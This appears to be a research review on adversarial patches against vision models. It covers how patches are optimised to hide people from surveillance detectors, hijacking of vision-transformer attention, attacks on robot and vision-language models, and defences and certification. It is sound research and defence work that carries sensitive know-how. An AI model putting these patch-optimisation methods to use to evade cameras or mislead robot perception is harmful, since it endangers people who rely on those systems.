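# Adversarial patches across vision transformers, thermal and depth sensors, natural-looking stickers and aerial camouflage

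## What an adversarial patch is and how its success is measured

An adversarial patch is a bounded pattern or material that an attacker optimises to make a vision model fail, then places in the camera's view. It may be a sticker on a table, a printed square held against the chest or a decal on the roof of a truck. The patch causes the model to miss an object it would otherwise have found, or to mislabel it. Researchers have studied such attacks mainly in areas where an error would have serious consequences. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) lists face recognition, self-driving cars, security cameras and remote sensing as examples.

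Early patches targeted ordinary colour cameras and convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build their output from small local filters. Later work attacked vision transformers, which divide an image into squares and relate them to one another, as well as thermal cameras, depth sensors and aerial detectors. Some later patches were also made to look like everyday designs. Published success rates are often high, but how much they mean depends on which model the attacker optimised the patch against, which model the testers used and what they counted as a failure, and papers differ on all three.

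### A patch and a faint perturbation

Patches belong to a larger family called adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered so that a model gets them wrong. The older kind spreads a faint change over the whole image. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

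where $x$ is the image, $f$ the model and $\delta$ the change. The bars measure the size of the change, for instance as the largest shift in any one pixel. The attacker may touch every pixel, but only lightly, so that a person sees no difference.

An attacker using a patch changes only one small region of the image, but can change that region in any way. This freedom makes the attack visible but also practical, because the attacker needs no access to the system. By contrast, an attacker using a faint perturbation has to alter the image file after the camera has produced it because, as Wei and colleagues point out, a camera has trouble capturing so slight a pattern.

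Brown, Mané and colleagues named the method in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They attacked image classifiers, which give a single label to a whole picture. VGG16, a CNN, labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. Printed attacks already existed, such as the eyeglass frames that Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues used against face recognition in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), but those had to be tailored to one wearer's face. The toaster sticker was a universal patch, a single pattern meant to work on any image, anywhere in the frame.

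Brown and colleagues attributed the result to the classifier's task. It must choose one label even when a picture contains several things, so it learns to look for the most salient one, and the patch is more salient than any real object. They therefore expected that an object detector would label a toaster patch as a toaster and still label the rest of the picture correctly. That may well be right for a patch built to look like a toaster. But two years later Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, built patches to hide people from a detector. A printed square about 40 centimetres wide, held in front of the body, could stop the detector from detecting the person behind it. Earlier attacks on detectors had mostly dealt with stop signs, which all look alike, whereas this patch had to work on people with different clothes, poses and sizes.

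### What a detector reports

A detector identifies and locates the objects in a picture, and its output is a list of boxes. YOLOv2, the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, divides the image into a grid and proposes five candidate boxes for each cell. Each candidate has a position, a size, an "objectness" score (how likely the box is to hold any object) and a score for each class, such as person or dog. Nearly all the candidates are empty, so the software discards those whose confidence falls below a threshold and shows the user only the rest.

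To decide whether a remaining box is correct, testers compare it with a reference box, usually one drawn by a person. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. This ratio is the intersection over union, and the customary threshold is 0.5. For two boxes of equal size to reach it, the shared area must be at least two thirds of each box.

A patch can therefore succeed in several ways. Liu and Xu (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Robustness*, sort attacks on detectors by whether they aim to make an object vanish, make the detector report one that does not exist, or change a label. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, sort failures by the model's output, which may be no box, a box around the patch, or a box around neither the patch nor the person. They consider a missing box the least dangerous,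 since a downstream system can at least detect that it received nothing. This holds only if that system has some other reason to expect a person, because a security camera that misses someone produces the same output as one pointed at an empty yard.

A patch's measured success can depend heavily on the detector's confidence threshold. Liang and colleagues tested a patch on Grounding DINO-Base, which detects whatever object the user names in words. They counted only people whom the model could still find behind a plain grey square. The same patch made the detector miss 3.6% of these people at a threshold of 0.1 and 77.4% at 0.4. The patch succeeds when it lowers the detector's confidence score below the threshold, so a higher threshold requires a smaller reduction.

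### How the optimisation works

Attackers usually make a patch in a loop, starting from a random pattern. Their software pastes the patch onto a training image, on or near the target object. Thys and colleagues found where to paste it automatically, by running the detector on pedestrian photographs and using the boxes it returned. The software then makes random changes to the pasted patch, such as rotating it slightly, resizing it, changing its brightness and adding noise. It runs the model on the picture and records the score that the attacker wants to lower. Next it computes the gradient, which gives the small colour change in each patch pixel that would lower the score fastest. It adjusts the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats the process with the next images. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

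Most papers minimise some version of one formula:

$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L_{\text{attack}}(A(p,x,t))\big] + \alpha\, L_{\text{print}}(p) + \beta\, L_{\text{smooth}}(p)$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $x$ is a training image, $t$ is a random transformation, and $A(p,x,t)$ is the image with the transformed patch pasted in. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over images and transformations. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much printability and smoothness count relative to fooling the model.

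The attack loss is the score that the patch is designed to lower, and the choice of score makes a large difference. Thys and colleagues tried three, and measured the share of people the detector still reported at a fixed threshold. Lowering the objectness score cut this share from 100% to 26.46%, lowering the product of objectness and class score cut it to 39.31%, and lowering only the "person" score cut it to 77.58%. The starting share was 100% by construction, because the same detector had supplied the reference boxes. Patches that lowered the class score tended to make the detector classify the person as something else, in one case a teddy bear, and that patch also looked like a teddy bear to the human eye. Such a patch is at a disadvantage against any model that has no teddy bear class.

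Other kinds of model require other scores. For vision-language models, which answer typed requests about an image, Liang and colleagues lowered the probability that the model would begin to write out a box. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) also attacks segmentation models, which label every pixel. For these models, the loss is the probability of "vehicle" on the vehicle's pixels, counted only where it exceeds a set level, so that the optimiser ignores pixels where the attack has already succeeded.

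The printability term goes back to the eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues. For each pixel of the patch it takes the distance to the nearest colour in a list $C$ of printable colours, and adds these distances up:

$$L_{\text{print}} = \sum_{p_i \in p} \min_{c \in C} |p_i - c|$$

The term is small when the patch keeps to colours on the list. Its weakness is that the list usually isn't based on the printer being used. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the printer's actual range was about 46% less saturated than the evenly spaced set of colours commonly used in such software.

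The smoothness term, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. If $d$ is the difference between a pixel and the one below it, and $r$ the difference between that pixel and the one to its right, then

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{\text{all pixels}} \sqrt{d^2 + r^2}$$

It steers the optimiser away from patterns that look like static and towards larger areas of even colour. From far enough away, a camera blurs fine detail, so an attack that depended on single pixels would fail.

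The average over transformations is called expectation over transformation and comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). Adversarial images that fooled a classifier from one angle had stopped working after a slight turn or a change of light, so the method optimises for many views instead of one. At each step, the software draws new random views and averages the gradient over them to look for a pattern that works across the whole range. The paper tests the method on a 3D-printed turtle with surface colours optimised to be classified as "rifle". In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. A baseball optimised to be classified as "espresso" was less successful, with 59 photographs labelled "espresso".

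Athalye and colleagues found that making an attack robust to a wider range of transformations generally requires a stronger change to the object. A patch's colours are already unrestricted, so the patch has to be larger instead. Brown and colleagues note that a patch that must work on every image and in every position has to be far larger than an attack fitted to one picture.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured what each ingredient contributes. They rebuilt real scenes as three-dimensional computer models, fixed patches to objects in them and moved a virtual camera around. Patches optimised without random transformations worked almost only from the view they were made for. Changes of geometry (angle, size, perspective) provided most of the benefit of these transformations, while blur and camera noise alone provided almost none. Changing the weight on printability made little difference,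 and smoothness helped slightly. The finding on geometry is convincing, but the one on printability is weaker than it looks because the patches in these renderings were never printed, so there were no printing errors for the printability term to guard against.

All of this assumes the attacker has white-box access, meaning a copy of the model, including its weights, from which to compute gradients. Liu and Xu describe two options for an attacker with black-box access, who cannot see inside the model. The first is to query the model many times and improve the patch by trial and error. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports suppressing 77.5% of detections this way, using only the detector's scores and a patch with a median area of 8.3%. However, it fits a new patch to each image, so the method is of little use to an attacker who wants to print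 one patch and carry it around. The second option is to optimise the patch against a model the attacker does have and hope it also works on the target. Brown and colleagues tested this by training a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth.

### Counting the failures

The attack success rate is the share of test objects on which the model fails when the patch is present. This rate means little unless the reader knows which objects were counted and how the model would have performed with something else in the patch's place.

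Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 cars in a set of photographs. With a patch on each car, it misses 27 of those 90, an attack success rate of 30%. With a plain board of the same size in the same position as a control, it misses 18, a failure rate of 20%. The net attack success is the difference between the two rates, 10 percentage points. The other 20 points, two thirds of the attack success rate, came from covering part of each car.

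The ten cars that the detector never found are excluded from the count because the attack did not hide them. A study that counted every miss among all 100 cars would report 37% for the same patch, assuming the detector still missed those ten. Shrestha and colleagues count an object only if the model located it in the clean picture with an overlap of at least 0.5 and, for detectors, a confidence of at least 0.5. If no object qualifies, they call the rate undefined, because zero would suggest that the model had withstood an attack.

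The board in the example is a size-matched control, an unoptimised object of the same size in the same place. Thys and colleagues used a square of random noise, Liang and colleagues a grey square, and Shrestha and colleagues the ordinary design from which their decal started. Brown and colleagues used a picture of a real toaster, which instead tests whether the patch does more than an ordinary picture of the target would. In the tests by Thys and colleagues, the detector missed 12.86% of people behind the noise square and 73.54% behind the best patch, so the net success was about 61 percentage points, and covering people alone explains little of the effect. Physical trials are often less careful. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) says that many assess printed patches only by eye, or with success rates over video frames that don't allow a fair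 comparison, and adds a blank screen and random noise as baselines.

Some papers use a different baseline. Yuan and Zhang's "attack gain" is the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it. This removes errors that a difficult viewing angle would have caused anyway, but still includes any effect the patch has simply by covering part of the object.

Net attack success has a defect too. Liang and colleagues point out that subtracting the control's failures can understate the pattern's effect when the control alone causes many. They prefer to keep only the images in which the model still finds the person behind the grey square, and to count how many of those detections the patch prevents. In the example with the cars, 72 remain. If the 18 cars lost to the board are all among the 27 lost to the patch, the patch prevents 9 of the 72 detections, or 12.5%. If none of them are,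 it prevents 27 of the 72, or 37.5%. Net attack success is 10 points in both cases. Distinguishing them requires a record of what happened to each car, which published totals rarely include.

Many papers on detectors report mean average precision (mAP) instead. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over classes. A stronger attack results in a lower mAP. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) uses mAP as its main measure across seven detectors. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) scores only one class, people, and takes the mean over overlap requirements from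 0.5 to 0.95.

Results in mAP do not convert into attack success rates, because average precision depends on how the detector ranks its boxes by confidence. If a patch lowered every person's confidence from 0.9 to 0.4, and no false box scored above 0.4, the ranking and the average precision would stay the same, but a camera with its threshold at 0.5 would detect nobody. A patch that makes the detector detect people who are not there can also lower the score without hiding anyone.

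### Realism and transfer

Papers call a patch "realistic" in at least three senses. It may be printable, meaning that a given printer and material can reproduce its colours. It may be physically workable, meaning that it fits on its intended surface and enough of it survives distance, angle and light to affect the model. Or it may be inconspicuous, meaning that people may overlook it because it resembles a logo, a shirt pattern or rust.

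A patch can have any of these properties without the others. The square of Thys and colleagues was printed and worked on camera, but nobody would mistake it for clothing. A pattern that looks natural on a screen may contain colours that no ink can reproduce. Shrestha and colleagues give the example of a decal that spans a truck's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed. Software can paste this decal into a picture, but a real truck has no continuous surface to stick it on. Liang and colleagues use the word "physical" for the kind of attack they have in mind, although they state that they printed nothing.

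"Transfer" can mean that a patch works on images it was not optimised on, on other models, or on other sensors. Any universal patch must do at least the first. Transfer to other models is harder. Thys and colleagues report that their patches did not carry over well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design. When Brown and colleagues tested their sticker on another company's phone app, it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. Transfer to other sensors is a separate problem. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, so printed colours that work against an ordinary camera may barely show up in a thermal image.

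The remaining kind of transfer is from an image file to a physical object, and digital tests can be poor predictors of it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) filmed a printed patch and found that the detector's average precision recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. Yuan and Zhang photographed printed patches on seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and compared the results with the usual digital method of warping the patch to fit the view and pasting it in. From less than a metre away and at an angle of 45 degrees or more, the pasted patch fooled the classifier in 59.85% of views and the printed one in 0.19%. Averaged over all views, the rates were much closer, at 51.72% for pasted patches and 45.26% for printed ones, partly because the digital method underestimated the printed patch's success when the camera faced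 it directly.

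## How a patch captures the attention of a vision transformer

In a vision transformer, any part of an image can affect any other part from the first layer on. In a CNN's first layers, each output depends on a few neighbouring pixels, so a patch in the corner at first changes only what the model computes for that corner. In 2021 and 2022, three research groups showed that attackers could exploit this property of vision transformers with a patch covering about 0.5% of the image.

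### Tokens and attention

A standard vision transformer takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, arranged in 14 rows of 14. It multiplies the pixel values of each square by a learned matrix to get a vector called a token, then adds information about the square's position. It also adds a "class token", which doesn't represent any part of the image, bringing the total to 197 tokens. Each layer updates the class token with information from the other tokens, and the model computes its final label from the class token.

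Each layer mixes the tokens by attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices with one row per token, and the model computes them by multiplying the tokens by three learned matrices. Row $i$ of $Q$ is token $i$'s query, row $j$ of $K$ is token $j$'s key, and row $j$ of $V$ is token $j$'s value. Queries and keys determine how strongly one token affects another, while values are the content that passes between them. The symbol $\top$ means that the rows and columns of $K$ change places, so $QK^\top$ contains the product of every query with every key. The number $d$ is the length of a query or key, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops the scores from growing with that length. The softmax function then turns each row of scores $z$ into positive weights that add up to 1:

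$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}}}$$

Token $i$ receives the average of all the values, weighted by $a_{ij}$. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in "heads" with different learned matrices. A typical model has twelve layers.

Attention is vulnerable because softmax exponentiates the scores. If all 197 scores for a query are equal, each token gets 1/197 of the weight, or about 0.5%. If one score rises by 10, its exponential grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,026, and that token's weight becomes 22,026/(22,026 + 196), or 99.1%, leaving 0.9% for the other 196 tokens. An attacker who controls one square controls one key and one value. If that key scores highly against every query, its value displaces nearly everything else the layer would have passed on.

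### Patch-Fool

Faint perturbations spread over the whole image harmed vision transformers less than CNNs and barely changed the transformers' attention weights. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore concentrated the perturbation in one square, with no limit on how much each pixel could change.

The attacker first has to choose a square. Fu and colleagues add up the weight that each token $j$ receives in layer $l$, over all heads $h$ and all tokens $i$:

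$$s_j^{(l)}=\sum_{h,i} a_j^{(l,h,i)}$$

They attack the square whose token has the highest total, by default in the fifth layer. Later layers are a poorer guide because each token has by then absorbed content from many squares. The attacker then optimises the pixels of the chosen square, $p$, to maximise

$$J = J_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \sum_{l}\sum_{h,i} a_p^{(l,h,i)}$$

$J_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which rises as the model's probability for the correct label falls. The second term is the attention that the attacked token receives in all layers, weighted by $\alpha = 0.002$. When the two terms would change the pixels in opposite directions, the method removes the part of the attention gradient that would reduce the classification loss.

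The tests used 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. They compared DeiT, a family of vision transformers, with ResNet, a widely used family of CNNs. DeiT-S normally labels 79.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but its accuracy fell to 6.3% when one square was attacked. ResNet-50, a CNN of similar size, fell from 76.2% to 24.0%. The largest models, DeiT-B and ResNet-152, had almost the same accuracy under attack, at 22.1% and 22.6%.

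Those figures come from the classification loss alone. Adding the attention term lowered DeiT-B's accuracy only from 22.1% to 19.0%, and adding it without the correction for conflicting gradients made the attack much weaker, leaving accuracy at 63.5%. The choice of square also mattered little, since a random square still reduced DeiT-S's accuracy to 7.4%. The attack therefore worked mostly because it could repaint a whole square, and targeting the attention weights added rather little.

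Fu and colleagues also tested adversarial training, a defence in which the model learns from images with faint perturbations added. With one square attacked, retraining raised accuracy from 4.0% to 22.5% for the small transformer DeiT-Ti and from 12.7% to 23.5% for the CNN ResNet-18. Accuracy on unattacked images fell by 6 percentage points for DeiT-Ti and 12 for ResNet-18. With two squares attacked, the retrained DeiT-Ti was again well behind, at 6.3% against 11.6% for ResNet-18.

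### Natural damage and adversarial patterns

Fu and colleagues used published models that their developers had trained in different ways, so the gap might reflect training rather than architecture. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, dealt with this by training DeiT-small and ResNet50 with identical settings, and the two models reached similar accuracy (79.9% and 78.8%). They also found that two common normalisation techniques could by themselves change a ResNet's vulnerability considerably, which justified the precaution.

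Their "fooling rate" is an attack success rate, measured only on images that both models label correctly when unaltered. They first damaged randomly chosen squares with 15 kinds of natural corruption, such as noise and blur, at the highest severity. With 96 of the 196 squares corrupted, DeiT-small got 7.4% of the images wrong and ResNet50 got 18.2% wrong. When they replaced the corruption with an optimised pattern, DeiT-small became the more vulnerable model. One adversarial square fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet50 on 30.6%. Two squares raised those rates to 95.4% and 59.3%.

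The corruption test is also a rough control for patch size. Natural damage to four squares hardly affected either model, so nearly all of the 61.5% must come from the pattern rather than from losing one square's content.

Gu and colleagues attribute both results to the transformer's attention, which gives little weight to a naturally corrupted square and too much to an adversarial one. Part of their evidence is a map of how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel. The attacked square accounted for 2.0% of the total sensitivity in DeiT-small and 0.4% in ResNet50, compared with 0.5% if sensitivity were spread evenly across the image. DeiT-small's share is clearly higher than ResNet50's but far below the 99% in the worked example, and in the maps most of DeiT's attention was still on the object.

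A comparison of other architectures is more persuasive. Mixer, which also cuts the image into squares but has no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4%, about the same as ResNet50's. Swin, a transformer whose tokens exchange information only within a local window, was as robust as the CNNs. LeViT, which combines convolution and attention, came in between. Attention across the whole image therefore probably explains the weakness, since cutting the image into squares is not enough to explain it.

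Their defence divides every score by a "temperature" $T$ greater than 1 before the softmax:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}/T}}$$

In the worked example, a temperature of 2 reduces the advantage from 10 to 5 and the token's weight from 99.1% to 43%. A temperature of 4 reduces the weight to about 6%. Gu and colleagues report that smoothing made transformers more robust at several temperatures with little loss of ordinary accuracy, though it did almost nothing for Swin. They don't describe a separate test with an attacker who adapts to the defence. Such an attacker would know $T$ and could aim for a proportionally higher score, so the benefit of smoothing depends on how high a single patch can push the score.

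*PatchGuard* (2025), a method for finding anomalies in images, supports the principle with a theoretical argument that an attacker can succeed with a smaller perturbation when attention is concentrated on few tokens. A base-size vision transformer became less vulnerable to a general gradient attack as its attention spread over more tokens.

### One key for every query

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) examined how high a patch can push the score. It first traced ordinary attacks' limited use of attention to the gradient. If a token has weight $a$, that weight changes with the token's own score at a rate of $a(1-a)$. This rate is 0.25 when the token has half the weight, but only about 0.005 when it has 0.5%, and about 0.01 when it has 99%. An optimiser that starts with an ordinary token therefore gets almost no signal that a higher score would help.

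Their measurements agree with this. A change in a token can affect a layer's output through the attention weights or through the values, and in a typical layer the gradient through the weights was about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Ordinary attacks thus mostly change the content that the patch passes on and treat the weights as if they were fixed.

Their attack, Attention-Fool, works on the scores before the softmax. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the attacker maximises

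$$L^{hl}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} z^{hl}_{j i^*}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $i^*$ is the token under the patch. This is the average score of the patch's key against every query. The attack combines heads and layers with a smooth version of the maximum, $\log\sum e^{L}$, so that the optimiser can concentrate on the most vulnerable ones. It adds the result to the usual classification loss. A variant raises only the score against the class token's query, since the label depends on that token.

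Lovisotto and colleagues found that queries tend to form one cluster and keys another, some distance away. Moving one key towards the query cluster therefore raises its score against nearly all the queries at once. If queries and keys were intermingled, moving a key closer to some queries would move it away from others. Training also makes the scores more sensitive. The largest singular value of the matrix that links queries and keys, which is the most it can stretch any vector, was 0.8 in the first layer of an untrained ViT-B and 61 after training.

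The test used 1,000 ImageNet images, with a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner that covered exactly one square. ViT-B's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 3.1% with the classification loss alone and to 0.1% with the attention loss added. ResNet50's accuracy stayed at 49.0%. The smallest transformers, ViT-T and DeiT-T, fell to 0%, the figure in the paper's abstract. But ViT-T had already reached 0% without the attention loss, so its result is poor evidence that the attention loss helps. A version of ViT-B that takes larger images, of 384 by 384 pixels, provides better evidence. The patch covers only 0.17% of those images, and adding the attention loss lowered accuracy from 13.2% to 1.9%. DeiT-B's accuracy fell less, from 16.8% to 13.1%.

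The attack's success also depended on the details of its loss. When the loss omitted a step that rescales queries and keys to a common average length, ViT-B kept about 80% accuracy. In the same tests, Patch-Fool's attention loss, which uses the weights after the softmax, reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 17.5%, although Lovisotto and colleagues had fixed the patch's position and changed the optimiser.

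They then attacked DETR, a detector that passes the output of a CNN through a transformer. The patch was again near the top left corner, away from most objects, and the attacker aimed to make the detector report nothing. The attention loss targeted one of at least 625 tokens, in the first transformer layer only. On 100 images, a 64-by-64-pixel patch (under 0.64% of the picture) lowered the mAP of one version, DETR-R101, from 54.4 to 31.8 with the ordinary loss and to 2.1 with the attention loss added. The scoring left out boxes that lay mostly under the patch, so the detector was missing objects elsewhere in the scene.

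The abstract's "less than 3%" applies only to that version at the largest patch size. The other three versions kept an mAP between 4.2 and 21.0. With a 56-pixel patch, which covers just under 0.5% of the picture, the lowest mAP was 3.3.

### Newer detectors and robot models

These attacks are now dated, both in their method and in the models they target. All three fitted a new pattern to each image and inserted it digitally at an exact position. Gu and colleagues found that a shift of one pixel removed most of the effect and that patterns rarely worked on another architecture. Many later detectors use deformable attention, in which each query draws on only a few points that the model selects, so no single key is available to all the queries.

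*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack by Alam and colleagues, who bypassed deformable attention with two patches. One patch redirects the points that nearby tokens attend to towards the other patch, which carries the adversarial pattern. The paper's own attack instead adds a faint perturbation to the whole image, optimised only to disturb attention at the tokens where objects lie. It lowered the mAP of DETR-R50 from 42.1 to 0.97. On DINO-Swin-L, a stronger detector with deformable attention, it lowered mAP from 56.8 to 1.44, while the best earlier attack had lowered it to 7.3.

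Deformable attention thus removed one way of capturing attention but did not make attention robust. Spreading each object token's attention in DETR-R50 evenly over the whole image, as an extremely high temperature would, reduced mAP to below 3. A defence that smooths attention too much would therefore ruin detection even without a patch.

Patches have also been used against models that control robots from camera images and typed instructions. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a universal patch for such models, with a loss that compares runs with and without the patch. The loss rewards extra attention to the patch from words relevant to the robot's action, and penalises extra attention to the rest of the image. *DRIFT* (2026) measured the effect of a patch on π0, a recent robot model, in a task involving a bowl. The patch region made up 3.5% of the image tokens and normally received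 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl". During the first three steps of a failed attempt, it received 28% to 33%. This is direct evidence that a patch can draw attention in a current model, though most of the attention still went elsewhere. Strong image compression largely blocked the attack in three of the task sets.

### Are transformers more robust than CNNs?

Early studies often reported this, but the answer depends on the test. The table gives the share of images that each model still labelled correctly. The rows from Gu and colleagues include only images that both models originally labelled correctly.

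| Study | What changed in the image | Transformer | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Whole image, very faint perturbation | DeiT-S 53.7% | ResNet-50 35.0% |
| Fu and colleagues | 0.5% of pixels, scattered over the image | DeiT-S 3.6% | ResNet-50 0.2% |
| Fu and colleagues | One square, repainted freely | DeiT-S 6.3% | ResNet-50 24.0% |
| Gu and colleagues | 96 squares, natural corruption | DeiT-small 92.6% | ResNet50 81.8% |
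| Gu and colleagues | One square, repainted freely | DeiT-small 38.5% | ResNet50 69.4% |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | 16 × 16 pixel patch in the corner | ViT-B 0.1% | ResNet50 49.0% |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | 16 × 16 pixel patch in the centre | ViT-B 0.2% | ResNet50 31.1% |

Transformers did better than CNNs against natural damage and faint or scattered changes, but worse when the attacker could repaint one whole square. The second and third rows show this most clearly, because the attacker changes about the same number of pixels in both and only their arrangement differs.

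The patch's position matters more for CNNs than for transformers. Moving it from the corner to the centre lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 18 points but changed the transformers' results little. With the patch in the centre, one transformer, DeiT-B with larger input images, kept 42.3% accuracy and beat ResNet50, although the patch covered a smaller share of its images.

The studies disagree about whether transformers or CNNs better resist faint changes confined to one square of the image. Fu and colleagues found that DeiT-S lost about 16% of its correct answers and ResNet-50 about 33% when no pixel could shift by more than 8/255 of its range. Under the same limit, Gu and colleagues found fooling rates of 4.1% for DeiT-S and 2.9% for ResNet-50, so the CNN resisted slightly better. Only Gu and colleagues had trained the two models alike, so some of the transformer's apparent advantage in Fu and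 colleagues' study may come from its training.

### Defences that filter pixels or alter tokens

Later defences are meant to weaken the patch before attention can spread its effect. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025), designed for images with several patches at once, starts by replacing each pixel with a kind of median of its neighbourhood, the colour with the smallest total distance to the colours around it. Neighbours count for more if they are close, similar in colour and in a region that receives much of the model's attention. The filter does this in windows of 3, 5 and 7 pixels and favours the window that gives the most consistent result.

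The model then classifies many copies of the filtered image, each showing only a small part of it, and takes a vote. A small patch appears in only a few copies. This second stage comes from an earlier defence, Smoothed-ViT.

Filtered-ViT had a robust accuracy of 46.3% on ImageNet pictures with four patches in the corners, each covering 1% of the image, against 31.2% for Smoothed-ViT. With one patch covering 4%, the scores were 36.7% and 35.3%, so the filter added only 1.4 percentage points. This may be because a 4% patch is about 45 pixels across in an image 224 pixels wide, so a 7-pixel window near its middle contains only patch pixels.

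Khanal and colleagues report no attack that takes the filter into account. Their "clean" accuracy is also hard to interpret, because it falls from 85.1% to 67.5% as the patches increase in number or size, even though clean images contain no patches.

STRAP-ViT works on the tokens and needs no retraining. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, observed that tokens under a patch have unusual statistics. The defence turns each token into a probability distribution $p$ and compares it with the average distribution $q$ for that position in clean images, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

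$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

$H$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they become more different. The defence selects the two to eight most unusual tokens and scrambles each with a random combination of three mathematical operations. The aim is to scramble at least half of the patch, so the defender needs some idea of how many tokens the patch covers.

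A patch of 40 by 40 pixels, about 3% of the image, cut the accuracy of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet from 80.5% to 3.6%. The defence restored it to 78.8% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.4 points. For DINOv2, a more recent vision model, the defence raised accuracy under the same attack from 7.2% to 83.9%.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker. They optimised patches to survive the three operations while keeping divergence below the highest value found in the clean image. These patches lowered accuracy by at most 15% from the clean baseline. That is encouraging, but the loss is far larger than the 2 to 3% that the paper gives as its main result, and the description is too brief to show how thoroughly the attack was optimised.

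The tables also contain errors. One accuracy is 100.3%, and the results for one attack using two, three and four patches are identical to those for a different attack using one patch at three sizes. These errors do not directly affect the main ImageNet result, but they are a reason to wait for a replication.

### Certified defences

A certified defence guarantees that, for a given image, no patch of a stated size can change the label, whatever its pattern or position. If the certificate is valid, this holds even against an attacker who adapts the patch to the defence.

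The most recent example, *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), classifies many copies of the image, each with a different region masked out. If a mask covers the whole patch, the label for that copy cannot depend on the patch. In one dimension, a mask of width $M$ can completely cover a patch of width $2r$ over a range of positions $M-2r$ wide, so an image of width $L$ needs at least $\lceil L/(M-2r)\rceil$ masks, where the brackets mean rounding up. *CertMask* arranges its masks in two dimensions so that at least six of them cover the patch wherever it is.

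For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracies of 77.6%, 75.5% and 74.0% against patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image. PatchCleanser, an earlier defence that masks each image twice, certified 66.4%, 62.1% and 59.0%. Accuracy on clean images stayed within a percentage point of the undefended model's 84.8%. The transformer had a higher certified accuracy than ResNet at every patch size, which fits Gu and colleagues' finding that transformers still classify well when part of an image is damaged.

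The guarantee assumes a single rectangular patch of known size. It also requires a lot of computation. The paper's formula gives about 1,080 masked copies of each image for a 3% patch and the 56-pixel masks used in the tests.

The vote raises a more serious doubt. If the copies disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the method returns that label, assuming that those are the six copies in which a mask covers the patch. Otherwise it returns the majority label. The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this rule then picks the correct label. Suppose a patch fools the model in every copy where it is visible except one. The correct label then appears seven times, so the rule for six does not apply and the method returns the majority label, which is wrong. Unless the certification procedure excludes such cases, the reported accuracies are too high.

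Even a sound certificate cannot be compared directly with the results of the other defences. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare their 78.8% with 62.1% for PatchCleanser, but their figure is accuracy against one particular attack, while PatchCleanser's is a lower bound on accuracy against any patch of a given, slightly smaller size.

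## Whether a patch works when it is moved or shown to another architecture

The attacks of 2021 and 2022 put their patch exactly on one of the squares that a transformer turns into tokens. Nobody can place a printed patch that precisely, because the grid of squares exists only inside the model and shifts across the scene whenever the camera moves. An attacker also may not know which model processes the camera's images. A practical patch therefore has to work in different positions and often on different models.

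### The alignment problem

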